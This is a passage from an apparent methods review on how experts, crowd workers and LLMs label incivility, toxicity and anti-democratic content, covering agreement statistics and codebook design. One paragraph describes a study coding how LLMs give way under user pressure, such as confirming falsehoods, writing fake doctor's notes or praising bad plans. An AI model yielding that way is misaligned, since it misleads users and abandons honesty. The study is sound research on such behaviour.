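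Hoover and colleagues reported Fleiss's kappa and PABAK for the foundations. PABAK is a kappa adjusted for how common a label is and for differences in how often annotators use it. For two annotators and a yes-or-no label, it equals twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. Suppose two annotators each find degradation in 3% of tweets but never in the same tweet. They agree on 94% of tweets, so PABAK is 0.88, while Cohen's kappa is −0.03. Ranking the foundations by PABAK therefore partly ranks them by how rare they are. Fleiss's kappa better indicates whether annotators can find a given foundation, although rare labels tend to lower it.

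### How V-Dem combines experts who use a scale differently

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, models disagreement between coders, whereas most content analysts try to reduce it through training. V-Dem asks experts on each country to score features of its politics year by year, and aims for at least five experts per question. On freedom from torture, for example, the middle scores on a five-point scale depend on whether officials practise torture "frequently", "occasionally" or in "a few isolated cases". Two experts who know the same facts can disagree about where "occasionally" starts.

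V-Dem's model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom from torture in each year, which nobody observes directly. An expert perceives that level with some error:

$$\tilde{y}_{ctr} = z_{ct} + e_{ctr}, \qquad e_{ctr} \sim N(0, \sigma_r)$$

Here $z_{ct}$ is the true level in country $c$ and year $t$, and $\tilde{y}_{ctr}$ is the level expert $r$ perceives. The typical size of the expert's error is $\sigma_r$, which is smaller for more reliable experts. Each expert then turns her perception into a score using her own thresholds, so a strict expert might need to perceive a higher level than a lenient one before she gives a 3.

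The model estimates the true levels, the experts' thresholds and their reliability together by finding the combinations that best fit all the scores. This requires experts who have judged the same things. If every expert scored only her own country, a lenient expert scoring a bad country could give the same scores as a strict expert scoring a good one. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to score additional countries, and has experts rate *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert gives a vignette a 3 and most others give it a 2, the model estimates lower thresholds for her and accounts for them when it uses her other scores. It gives more weight to reliable experts and produces a range of plausible values for each country and year.

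The experts that the model rates as reliable tend to be more confident in their answers, vary their scores more, and know more about the context. This is reassuring, since an expert who gave every country the same score would deserve little weight. But the model estimates reliability largely from how consistent experts' scores are with each other, so it cannot identify a lone expert who is right when all the others are wrong, or a change of mood that affects all the experts at once.

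Expert-based measures had been showing a worldwide decline in democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts may have become more pessimistic as a group, perhaps because the news was full of stories about democratic decline, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only experts can detect. Little and Meng did not rule out a real decline, but argued that the existing evidence didn't justify the claim.

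Knutsen and colleagues (2024), who include several of V-Dem's leaders, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that supposedly objective indicators have their own problems and cover only part of what democracy means. For example, a government can harass newspapers and pack the courts but still lose an election, and a count of electoral turnovers would not reflect those abuses.

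Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues (2024) looked for bias more directly in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, using 19 waves of surveys about democracy in the United States. Experts who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts, and neither were those who were vocal about American democracy on Twitter. This counts against the idea that a pessimistic subgroup drives the ratings. But it doesn't rule out a shift among political scientists generally, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no direct test of Little and Meng's hypothesis. A better test would have experts rate the same vignettes about imaginary countries every few years. If the scores fell, the experts' standards would have changed.

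### Do coders agree more about what they can point to?

The evidence for this is weaker than textbook advice about manifest and latent content suggests. Vulgarity fits the pattern well. But coders in the Arizona study agreed more about implied dishonesty than about name-calling, even though insults are usually explicit. In Rossini's study, coders agreed more about intolerance than about the topic of a news story. On Facebook, they also agreed more about intolerance (0.90) than about whether a comment was a reply (0.78), which they could often tell from a name or the use of the reply button.

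The low-scoring categories seem to be easy to confuse with similar ones. Name-calling is close to aspersion, a story about a protest against a new law could go under civil society or public policy, and the manifesto scheme has dozens of such overlaps. Swear words are harder to mistake for something else. This explanation was formed after the results were known and rests on a handful of categories, so it needs testing. People would have to rate how much inference each category requires and how easily it is confused with others before anyone calculates agreement. If the explanation holds up, designers of coding schemes may gain more from merging categories that coders confuse than from avoiding latent constructs.

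High agreement can also come from habits that aren't in the codebook, as Krippendorff's warnings about training imply. For example, two Brazilian coders might decide during a practice round that "coxinha", a mocking word for well-off conservatives, counts as name-calling, and never write the decision down. The manifesto test was a better check on written instructions because the project had trained many coders with a common handbook. They did badly, though it's hard to say how much was due to the handbook and how much to the number of categories.

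Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) criticize training coders until they reach some threshold and then settling the remaining disagreements arbitrarily. They show that this can severely bias estimates of how common a category is. At Rossini's alpha of 0.83 for incivility, one coder could call 34% of comments uncivil and the other 42%, if the same coder chose "uncivil" every time they disagreed. To tell whether a feed reduced incivility by a few percentage points, a designer would need to know which coder's threshold the labels follow. The simplest check is to publish each coder's rates alongside alpha, then give the codebook to a second team that has never met the first.

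## Surveys and crowd labels: where lay readings differ from expert definitions

Most crowd workers haven't studied an expert definition, and neither have the people whose feeds an objective will change. When researchers have asked such people what they find uncivil, toxic or undemocratic, their answers have often differed from the expert definitions.

### Civility

Experts define incivility differently. Some treat it as a breach of good manners, such as shouting, swearing or name-calling. Others define it, regardless of manners, as breaking the norms of democratic debate, for example by refusing to compromise or spreading misinformation. Muddiman (2017), in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, calls these personal-level and public-level incivility and tests whether the public also distinguishes between them.

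She wrote 24 one-sentence descriptions of political behaviour, based on news coverage. Eight described personal-level incivility, eight described public-level incivility, two could be either, and six were civil. She asked 258 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate each description from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). Two years later she repeated the study, with slightly altered descriptions, on 1,024 people who better resembled American internet users.

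| | First sample (258) | Second sample (1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, personal-level incivility | 3.88 | 3.64 |
| Average rating, public-level incivility | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Average rating, civil behaviour | 1.68 | 1.95 |
| Personal-level against public-level (Cohen's d) | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Other party's politicians against own party's (Cohen's d) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. Respondents considered both kinds of behaviour uncivil but judged bad manners more harshly.

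Respondents also drew the line between personal-level and public-level incivility in a different place from Muddiman. She used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that the same people tend to rate alike. By the loadings she reports, 4 of the 16 statements she had classified fell into the other group. For example, she had classed misleading campaign adverts as public-level because misinformation damages democratic debate, but respondents' ratings grouped them with shouting and name-calling. She had classed a claim that opponents are wrong on most issues as personal-level, but the ratings grouped it with refusals to compromise. Yet two coders had applied her distinction to news texts fairly consistently, with alphas of 0.77 and 0.78.

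It isn't clear that the public has separate concepts of personal-level and public-level incivility. In the second sample, a model that separated the two fitted the ratings only slightly better than a model that combined them. Kenski, Coe and Rains surveyed people about online comments and found that the public does not divide incivility along the dimensions scholars use. They tested the same five categories they had given to coders in the Arizona newspaper study, alongside two kinds of civil comment. Respondents were most likely to consider name-calling and vulgarity uncivil.

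Choosing categories by their reliability can therefore conflict with what the public finds uncivil. The Arizona coders agreed well on vulgarity but much less on name-calling. A designer who kept only categories with an alpha above 0.70 would drop name-calling and keep accusations of lying, even though the public is more likely to find name-calling uncivil.

Lay people agree about severe cases. In *What Is Political Incivility?*, Stryker, Conway and Danielson (2016) asked students about 23 types of potentially uncivil behaviour. Over 80% considered slurs and threats of harm very uncivil, but fewer than 40% said the same of interruptions or attacks on someone's character. Stryker, Conway and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Replication Note* that the sample represented only undergraduates at a single university in the American Southwest. Still, a designer who wants a construct that users already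 share would do better to start with slurs and threats than with everything experts call uncivil.

The speaker's party also affects what people call uncivil. In one of Muddiman's descriptions, a politician calls the opposing party delusional. Some respondents read that the speaker was Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat, and others that it was Nikki Haley, a Republican. Across all the descriptions in the first sample, people rated the other party's politicians 0.45 points less civil than their own party's for the same behaviour, which is almost exactly the gap between personal-level and public-level incivility. Lay raters seem to take the speaker's party into account when judging incivility, which no expert codebook would tell coders to do.

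In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia argue that incivility depends on context and exists only as a perception. In February 2024 they showed 1,884 American respondents tweets in which invented candidates insulted or ridiculed their opponents, such as "Idiots, the lot of them! #Morons". They varied the speaker and the circumstances, and asked respondents to rate how impolite and how inappropriate each attack was from 0 to 100.

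Respondents rated attacks from their own party 2.7 points lower than attacks from a candidate of undisclosed party, and attacks from the other party 3.9 points higher. None of the researchers' preregistered predictions held, and two effects ran the opposite way. For example, they had expected people to be more tolerant of insults in a campaign already full of them, but ratings there were 3.6 points higher. With a standard deviation of 23 points, these shifts seem too small to justify the title. The average ratings are more revealing, at 60 for impoliteness but only 46 for being "not normal". Many respondents apparently thought the tweets were rude but normal for politicians. A codebook that lists insults as uncivil would capture only the judgement that they were rude.

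### Toxicity

Perspective is a Google classifier that scores comments for toxicity. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Google has announced that it will close the service at the end of 2026, but many researchers have used its scores as their measure of toxicity, so their results will still depend on this definition.

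This definition differs from those in the civility codebooks because it makes a lay reader's reaction part of the construct. Google trained the classifier on labels from crowd workers, asking for their own reactions instead of giving them a detailed rule. Suppose a comment calls someone a clueless idiot. A worker who has spent years on a rowdy football forum would stay in the discussion, while one who recently went through weeks of online abuse would close the page. They would label the comment differently, and neither would be wrong by Perspective's definition. Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic, so it depends on which readers Google had in mind.

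*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2021) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Tuning a toxicity classifier to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86% on average, which suggests that people mean different things by "toxic" and don't differ only in how carefully they read.

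These results don't prove a difference in meaning, though. People who have experienced harassment might have the same concept of toxicity as everyone else but a lower threshold for using the label. They would then rank comments in the same order as other people but flag more of them. V-Dem's model for combining expert scores could correct for that kind of difference.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked 641 people to rate a small set of posts and 173 people to rate a larger one. Some posts contained anti-Black language, some were in African American English, and some were vulgar. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Thresholds alone can't explain this pattern, because raters with a higher threshold would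 have flagged fewer posts of both kinds. Adjusting for strictness also can't reconcile two raters who rank the same posts in opposite orders.

The study measured associations, so it can't show that the beliefs caused the labels. But it does show that raters have different standards for "likely to make you leave a discussion", rather than applying one standard more or less strictly. A classifier trained on a crowd's labels learns some mixture of the raters' standards, which depends on who signed up.

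### Anti-democratic attitudes

Expert definitions of anti-democratic attitudes often come from survey questions. Jia, Hancock and colleagues included support for partisan violence among the variables they built into their feed. Surveys have commonly measured it by asking how justified people think it is for their own party to use violence to advance its political goals.

Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* that survey questions on this topic leave "violence" undefined and that some respondents answer without paying attention. One respondent may picture a shove at a rally while another pictures an assassination. In four survey experiments with 4,904 people, the researchers asked about specific acts of violence and checked whether respondents had taken in what they read. Their median estimate of support for partisan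 violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% for earlier estimates.

Careless answers can greatly inflate estimates of a rare attitude. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether they support violence, and four of the five answer options express some degree of support. Of the 850 who pay attention, 17 (2%) support it. The other 150 pick an option at random, so about 120 of them appear to support it. The survey then reports 13.7% support, although nearly nine in ten of the apparent supporters weren't reading the question. These random errors don't cancel out because far more non-supporters can be miscounted as supporters than the reverse.

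Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose survey questions were among those criticized, replied in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (2022). They see support for violence as conditional, so someone who condemns a particular unprovoked attack may still endorse violence in other circumstances, such as after the other side has used it. On that view, questions about specific crimes measure something narrower than the attitude Kalmoe and Mason wanted to study. Westwood and colleagues answered that surveys are a poor way to measure attitudes this rare.

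The reply partly answers the charge of vagueness, since a researcher can reasonably want to know about conditional support, and a question about one crime won't measure it. But it doesn't justify counting careless answers, which aren't support for violence under any definition. If designers turn the survey question into a rating instruction for an LLM judge, the instruction will be vague too. For example, whether the post "if they come for our votes, we hit back" supports partisan violence depends on what "hit back" means and whether conditional support counts, and the original question doesn't resolve either point.

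The public's understanding of democracy seems close to the experts'. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2024) found that people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States consistently see elections and civil liberties as key components of democracy. Most political scientists would accept that list.

People who agree on the list can still disagree about cases. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2023) ran survey experiments in the United States and 22 democracies worldwide, varying whether a politician respected democratic rules and whether the politician pursued policies the respondent liked. Respondents tended to see undemocratic behaviour as more democratic when it served a policy they wanted, and to see a politician who had broken no democratic rule as undemocratic when they disliked the policy.

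The two findings are compatible, because someone can sincerely say that free courts are essential to democracy and still decide that a particular court was obstructing the people. This matters for designers who ask users to approve an objective in advance. Nearly everyone might approve a promise to show less anti-democratic content, then disagree about which posts it covers when the posts concern their own side.

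### When averaging recovers the expert answer

The strongest evidence that lay labels can substitute for expert ones comes from party manifestos. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) split British manifestos into sentences and asked crowd workers whether each was about economic policy, social policy or neither. Workers also placed each policy sentence on a five-point scale. The researchers screened out careless workers using test sentences with known answers. Individual workers still made many errors, but when the researchers combined many judgements of many sentences, the parties' positions closely matched those from surveys of political scientists. Three of the researchers, Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov, had earlier documented that trained coders did poorly with the manifesto project's 56 categories.

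To see why this worked, suppose that $n$ workers rate a sentence. Their average is

$$\bar{x} = t + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

Here $t$ is the rating the expert definition calls for, $b$ is any departure from it that the workers share, and $e_j$ is worker $j$'s own error. If the workers' own errors are independent and have mean zero, their average shrinks towards zero as the number of workers $n$ grows, but $b$ does not change.

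In the manifesto study, $b$ was probably small. The instructions defined the two policy areas, and most people who follow politics know that a promise to cut taxes and privatize services is to the right of a promise to raise taxes and nationalize services. The researchers averaged over all the sentences in a manifesto, so errors that differed from sentence to sentence could cancel out too. They mainly compared parties with each other, so a habit of rating everything slightly too far left would have shifted all the parties together without changing the comparison.

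Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, give figures for how much averaging improves reliability when raters have to infer more. Four to seven crowd workers rated how much trust, sociability and competence each social media post attributed to a person or group, on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers calculated alpha, then repeatedly split the raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings.

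| | Alpha | Correlation between half-crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Sociability | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Competence | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The averages are more repeatable than the individual ratings in every row, as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts. If two single raters correlate at $r$, the averages of two groups of $n$ raters should correlate at

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

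If we take alpha as a rough value for $r$, the competence ratings would need five raters per post to reach 0.68 and 21 to reach 0.90. With enough raters, the formula gives a figure close to 1 for any construct on which people agree even slightly. But two crowds' ratings can also correlate highly because both crowds depart from the expert definition in the same way.

One of Ayesh and colleagues' examples shows how that could happen. A post accuses Hillary Clinton of hiding her emails and lying, and its illustrative labels are high distrust and moderate competence. The post doesn't mention her abilities, though hiding things may imply some skill. Raters are supposed to answer 0 when they see no information about competence, but 0 also stands for a neutral judgement. An average near zero could therefore mean that the post contains no information about competence, that it is neutral, or that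 raters disagreed strongly in both directions.

Averaging also can't remove a bias that depends on who is in the crowd. In Muddiman's first sample, 59% of respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 22% were Republicans or leaned Republican. Suppose both groups rate the other side's politicians 0.45 points less civil than their own side's for the same behaviour. Together, this 81% of the sample would rate Republican politicians about 0.2 points less civil, on average, than Democratic politicians who behaved the same way. Recruiting 10,000 more people in the same proportions would only measure that gap more precisely. Recruiting equal numbers from each party would remove it, but the study's designer would have to know beforehand to balance the sample by party.

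Balancing does not help when raters apply opposite standards. If half of a crowd rates a post 1 for toxicity and the other half rates it 5, the average of 3 matches nobody's rating. A feed that ranked by averages would treat the post just like one that everybody rated 3. This was less of a problem for the manifesto researchers, who wanted one position for a whole document, than it is for a feed, where the decision about each post affects what someone sees.

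### Whose meaning should govern

The best argument for using the expert definition is that it is the one researchers tested. Suppose an experiment shows that people become less hostile to the other party when a feed demotes posts that deny that party's right to hold office. If crowd workers later label posts by their own sense of "anti-democratic", the feed will demote different posts, and the experiment will no longer be strong evidence of the feed's effects. Radford and Joseph think social theory should settle such definitions, and they warn against relying on a quick crowd-labelling task because it is convenient.

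An expert definition can also protect people from partisan judgement. Krishnarajan's respondents adjusted their idea of democracy to fit the policies they wanted. If lay judgement decided which posts were anti-democratic, the larger party could excuse its own side. A written rule at least requires the same label for Haley and Wasserman Schultz when they say the same thing, and outsiders can check whether the rule was followed.

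But this argument only covers definitions that someone has tested in the relevant way. High agreement between coders shows that people can apply a definition, not that reducing what it describes will do any good. Appealing to "the expert definition" of civility also doesn't settle much, since experts disagree about whether bad manners count as incivility.

The best argument for using lay meanings is that many of the effects designers care about depend on lay perceptions. Muddiman cites experimental work in which people's perceptions of incivility explained how uncivil news affected them. Vargiu and colleagues found that whether respondents punished a candidate for an attack depended partly on how uncivil they thought it was. If a post does harm because readers take it as an insult, designers who use a definition that leaves out readers' perceptions will miss harmful posts and demote harmless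 ones. Another argument is that people in authority have often called protesters uncivil for challenging them, and an expert definition can repeat that judgement while appearing neutral.

Lay meaning is always some particular group's meaning, though, and the ratings in Sap and colleagues' study give reason not to assume that an ordinary crowd will be fair to the people with least power. If many raters in a crowd found African American English toxic, their labels would penalize its speakers for their dialect. Anyone who wants to define a construct by its lay meaning therefore has to say whose meaning counts, and why.

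Whether to use a lay or expert definition probably depends on what the platform promises its users. If a forum promises discussions that its members won't want to leave, it should measure members' reactions, even where experts disagree. If a feed promises to show less support for political violence, it should use a definition that experts have developed and tested, because the harm to a victim doesn't depend on whether most readers disapprove. Lay surveys can still show where users will misread that promise. For example, a platform that wants to demote refusals to compromise could keep the public-level definition but avoid calling the setting "civility", since many users will expect that word to mean fewer insults.

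## Experiments that change the codebook

In most of the studies described so far, all the raters had the same instructions, so the results can't show how much of the disagreement came from those instructions. Researchers can find out by keeping the texts the same and changing the instructions.

### How researchers make a codebook

Researchers usually draft a codebook, pilot it on a small sample of texts, compare the raters' labels and revise the rules that caused disagreement. They then freeze the wording and test it on new texts. Each revision fits the rules to the texts that prompted it, so agreement on those texts will overstate how well the codebook works on others.

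Halterman and Keith propose a standard set of components for each category in a codebook. Their entry for "riot", from the codebook on political violence in Pakistan, has all of them.

| Component | Purpose | In the riot entry |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The exact word the rater must return | RIOT |
| Definition | The category in about one sentence | A violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent |
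| Clarification | Further rules for including cases | Neither group may be a state force, unless there are two or more clashes around one event |
| Negative clarification | Cases that fall outside | Students of the Lal Masjid, a mosque, against the police |
| Positive example | A text that fits | Activists from one student federation clash with a rival federation, and five people suffer bullet wounds |
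| Negative example | A text that looks similar but doesn't fit, with the reason | A mob beats police officers who raided a gambling den |

The negative example shows why a pilot is useful. Coders are supposed to label the gambling-den incident a "violent political demonstration" because it involves police. But that category requires a crowd that mobilized in response to a political event, and a raid on a gambling den is hardly a political event. The example conflicts with the definition, as it does in the case of the killing over a land dispute. If coders piloted the entry on a few stories about crowds fighting police over traffic fines, they would probably disagree about the label, and the codebook's writers would know to add a rule.

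*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) documents the whole procedure for one codebook, which classifies what LLMs do when a user presses them to confirm a falsehood, write a fake doctor's note or applaud a bad plan. Parikh read 40 transcripts, noted 97 kinds of behaviour and grouped them into a draft. Six LLM coders applied the draft to every transcript, and he compared their labels with his own, code by code, to find definitions that could be read in two ways. He then dropped one code, split another, tightened the weakest definition and froze the codebook. The final version had one main label, for whether the model held its position or gave way, and 17 codes for how it did so.

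When the LLM coders used the codebook, their main labels agreed with Parikh's at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 on 198 transcripts that were not the source of any of its examples. With a set of rules he had written earlier, the same coders reached only 0.68 to 0.81 on those transcripts. Since Parikh wrote the codebook and also supplied the reference labels, the improvement partly measures how well the codebook conveys his own judgement. Other people found the codebook harder to apply, and when Parikh and two trained assistants used the 17 codes on 50 new transcripts, their alpha was 0.46.

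Parikh also tried a further revision and abandoned it. It raised agreement among the LLM coders, so it would have looked like an improvement by that measure alone, but it didn't bring them closer to any of the people who had coded independently.

A pilot also seems hard to replace with an LLM's predictions. Parikh asked three other models to predict which of the 17 codes two readers would apply consistently. The models' combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual ranking, and with so few codes, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance.

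Comparing labels shows where raters disagree but not how each of them read the rule. Survey researchers study how people understand a question through cognitive interviewing, in which they ask people to think aloud as they answer it or to put it in their own words. A codebook's writers could do the same with a handful of raters. They might discover that one rater takes "attacking people because of their religion" to include mocking a religion itself, while another thinks it requires a target who is a person. Asking raters whether a definition is clear is a weaker test, because they can misread it and still find it clear.

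### Own views, a short definition or full guidelines

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether a definition helps people agree about hate speech. They had first labelled German tweets about refugees themselves and reached an alpha of only 0.38, although they knew the published definitions. They then recruited 56 people to judge whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. They randomly assigned 25 people to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 to see no definition.

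Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. The definition also did little to change which tweets people called hate speech. Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that applied the label to each tweet, and these shares correlated at 0.90 between the groups. With so few people and tweets, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but it would probably have detected a large one.

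Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, but added a group with much more detailed instructions. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
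| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The middle group was told to apply criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal views. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who get little instruction fall back on their own opinions, which would also explain the result with Twitter's definition.

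The detailed guidelines raised agreement greatly, but the experiment can't show why. They were longer than the short definition, covered more cases and may have made people read more carefully, and any of these could have raised agreement. Both experiments also concern hate speech, a term most people already have a view on. A short definition might work better for an unfamiliar construct, where raters have less of an opinion to fall back on.

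Röttger and colleagues think detailed guidelines suit some projects and not others. They distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which collects raters' own beliefs, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks raters to apply one belief that the researchers have written down. If a platform wants to know what its users find hateful, the kappa of 0.20 shows how little those users agree, not that they rated badly. If it wants to enforce a policy, the same kappa shows that raters aren't applying the policy consistently. Röttger and colleagues consider it a mistake to leave the choice open, because the labels then represent neither the range of opinion nor any particular rule.

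### Is the feature present, or does the post break a rule?

Changing the question can change the labels even if the definition stays the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label items differently when they answer a factual question than when they judge whether an item violates a rule based on the same facts. Using a model trained on the factual answers to judge violations introduces notable measurement error.

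Suppose a forum bans insults. One group of raters says whether each comment contains an insult, and another says whether each comment breaks the rule against insults. A rater might see an insult in "you absolute muppet" but not think it breaks the rule when one friend says it to another. If the forum trained a model on the first group's labels, the model would remove comments that the second group would leave up.

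The German experiment found a similar gap. People who saw no definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but would have banned only 17.6%. Those who saw the definition called 32.6% hate speech and would have banned the same share, answering the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues think these participants brought their opinions into line with the definition. But the definition came from Twitter's rules and lists things users may not do, so anyone who thought a tweet met it had little reason to say it should not be banned.

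If a feed demotes posts, the rating question should be about demotion. The same person may give different answers to "Does this post express partisan animosity?" and "Should the feed show this post less under our rule on partisan animosity?" An agreement coefficient for the first question is therefore weak evidence of how consistently raters would answer the second.

### Adding context or discussion

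Better general instructions can't fix every case. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) instead worked on individual texts, separating two sources of uncertainty in a group's judgements: ambiguity, where raters can't tell what to make of an item, and disagreement, where they can but reach different answers. One way to distinguish them is to let raters give a range instead of a single score. If everyone rates a comment's toxicity as "somewhere from 1 to 5", the comment is ambiguous. If half say "1 or 2" and half say "4 or 5", they disagree.

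After a first round of ratings, Chen and Zhang chose a remedy for each item, either adding context or having the raters deliberate. They tested this on ratings of how similar word pairs were and how toxic online comments were. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments, while disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%. In a simulation, applying the same remedy to every item reduced one kind of uncertainty on average but increased the other, whereas choosing a remedy for each item reduced both.

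Disagreement about toxicity fell by only half as much as disagreement about word pairs. This is what we would expect if people have different standards for toxicity, since discussion doesn't necessarily change them. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because items with extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement, whatever happens in between. Krippendorff's warning about consensus also implies that someone has to add the raters' decisions to the codebook.

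### Rewriting the codebook for one task

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewrote the codebook for a task from Schub's 2022 study of what American officials told their leaders during Cold War crises. Raters decided whether a text was mainly about an adversary's politics, such as a ruler's hold on power or willingness to keep fighting, or about military matters, such as troop movements. The three researchers labelled 100 texts without discussing them, and 13 LLMs labelled the same texts. One researcher then wrote a more detailed codebook, and all the raters labelled the texts again.

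With the new codebook, alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent LLMs also agreed more with the people than before, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. But two small models from 2024, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble applying longer instructions consistently.

The human result is less secure than it looks because the same people labelled the same texts twice, so practice may have helped them, and one of them had written the new rules. A small randomized test with crowd workers avoids these problems. Ten workers used the old codebook and 12 used the new one on the same 20 texts, half of which Nakamura and colleagues had picked because LLMs disagreed about them most. Alpha among the workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36. The preregistered measure of disagreement fell by a statistically significant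 amount, equivalent to going from a 70–30 split on each text to about 83–17.

It's unclear what in the new codebook caused the improvement. Nakamura and colleagues say it has clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But in the two versions printed in their appendix, the definition and rules are the same, and the guidance on mixed cases largely warns that they may be hard to code. The main difference is four sample texts from Schub's article. One military example discusses attacks on base camps in Cambodia, and one political example discusses whether Trujillo, the Dominican dictator, was about to fall. If raters used these two versions, the examples caused nearly all of the improvement. The appendix may not show the first version correctly, though, because the rules in that version are much longer than those for the other 13 studies.

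### Which parts of a codebook raise agreement

Short definitions did not raise agreement in either hate speech experiment, and Nakamura and colleagues found that definitions helped LLMs only slightly. The team tested seven open-weight models on texts from 14 studies, using all 64 combinations of six prompt components. Including classification rules raised a model's average agreement with the three human coders by about 3.1 percentage points. A list of keywords and synonyms added 1.6 points, telling the model what role to play added 1.3, and the definition added 0.6.

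These effects are small, but they don't show that definitions are useless. Nakamura and colleagues aimed for definitions of no more than ten words, and their rules repeated much of the definitions' content, so a definition adds little for a model that already has the rule. For climate security, the definition was framing climate change as an international security threat, and the rule for "yes" was that the text describes climate as an issue of security, conflict or instability. The test also didn't vary the instructions given to people.

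The rules probably help by settling borderline cases. Someone who knows roughly what climate security means can still be unsure how to label a speech that says rising seas threaten a nation's survival. Nakamura and colleagues' first codebook only listed such speeches as borderline. In the revised version, raters label them "yes" only if the text clearly presents a direct threat and conveys urgency. This explanation fits the results for trained coders, whose low-scoring categories seemed to be the ones that were easy to confuse with others.

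Examples can also guide raters without stating a rule. Psychologists have long used rating scales that attach an example to each point. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, argue that LLMs need such anchors too, because a model with a vague rubric may judge by surface features such as fluent or promotional language. The Cold War task may be evidence that examples help, but the six components in the prompt experiment didn't include any. To separate the effects of rules and examples on people, researchers could randomly assign raters to receive a definition alone, a definition with rules, a definition with examples, or all three.

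More detail means more work, even if it helps. Röttger and colleagues note that long guidelines require training and enough time for raters to look things up, and that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Even long guidelines won't cover every post, so raters will sometimes have to use their own judgement.

### Better understanding or a simpler rule

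Agreement can rise because raters understand the concept better, or only because they have an easier rule to follow. Suppose two raters label 100 posts for support for political violence. They both see it in 10 posts, both see none in 70, and are both unsure about the other 20. If each guesses at random on those 20, they will disagree on about 10 of them, and kappa will be about 0.69. Adding the instruction "when in doubt, answer no" raises kappa to 1, although neither rater understands political violence any better. Nakamura and colleagues warn against this practice because it can raise agreement at the expense of validity.

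Judging from the agreement figures in Röttger and colleagues' study, the less common label made up about 17% of all labels with the detailed guidelines, compared with about 20% in the other two groups. So raters didn't agree simply by giving nearly every post the same label. They could still have relied on a shortcut, such as looking for slurs.

Nakamura and colleagues compared their labels for the Cold War texts with the original ones from Schub's study. With the new codebook, they disagreed with the original labels about as often as with each other, which was at most about 18% of the time, given their alpha of 0.64. They therefore seem to have moved towards Schub's concept rather than a rule of their own. The evidence from the crowd workers is weaker. Their agreement with the three researchers rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance, even though they agreed much more with each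 other.

A more direct test would use new texts on which the shortcut and the concept give different answers. For example, a rater who had seen the four Cold War examples might conclude that texts about attacks are military and texts about named rulers are political. That rater would mislabel an adviser's report that months of bombing had not weakened an enemy's will to fight, because the report is full of military language but is about political resolve.

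Researchers could also ask raters which rule they used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record this, so the link between rule and label is lost. The paper proposes storing both for every text, and mentions only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that did something similar. If two raters label the bombing report "political" and both cite the rule about resolve, they are probably applying the same concept. If one of them cites the rule about domestic politics instead, they agree on the label but may well disagree about the next text.

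## When a stricter codebook measures a narrower concept

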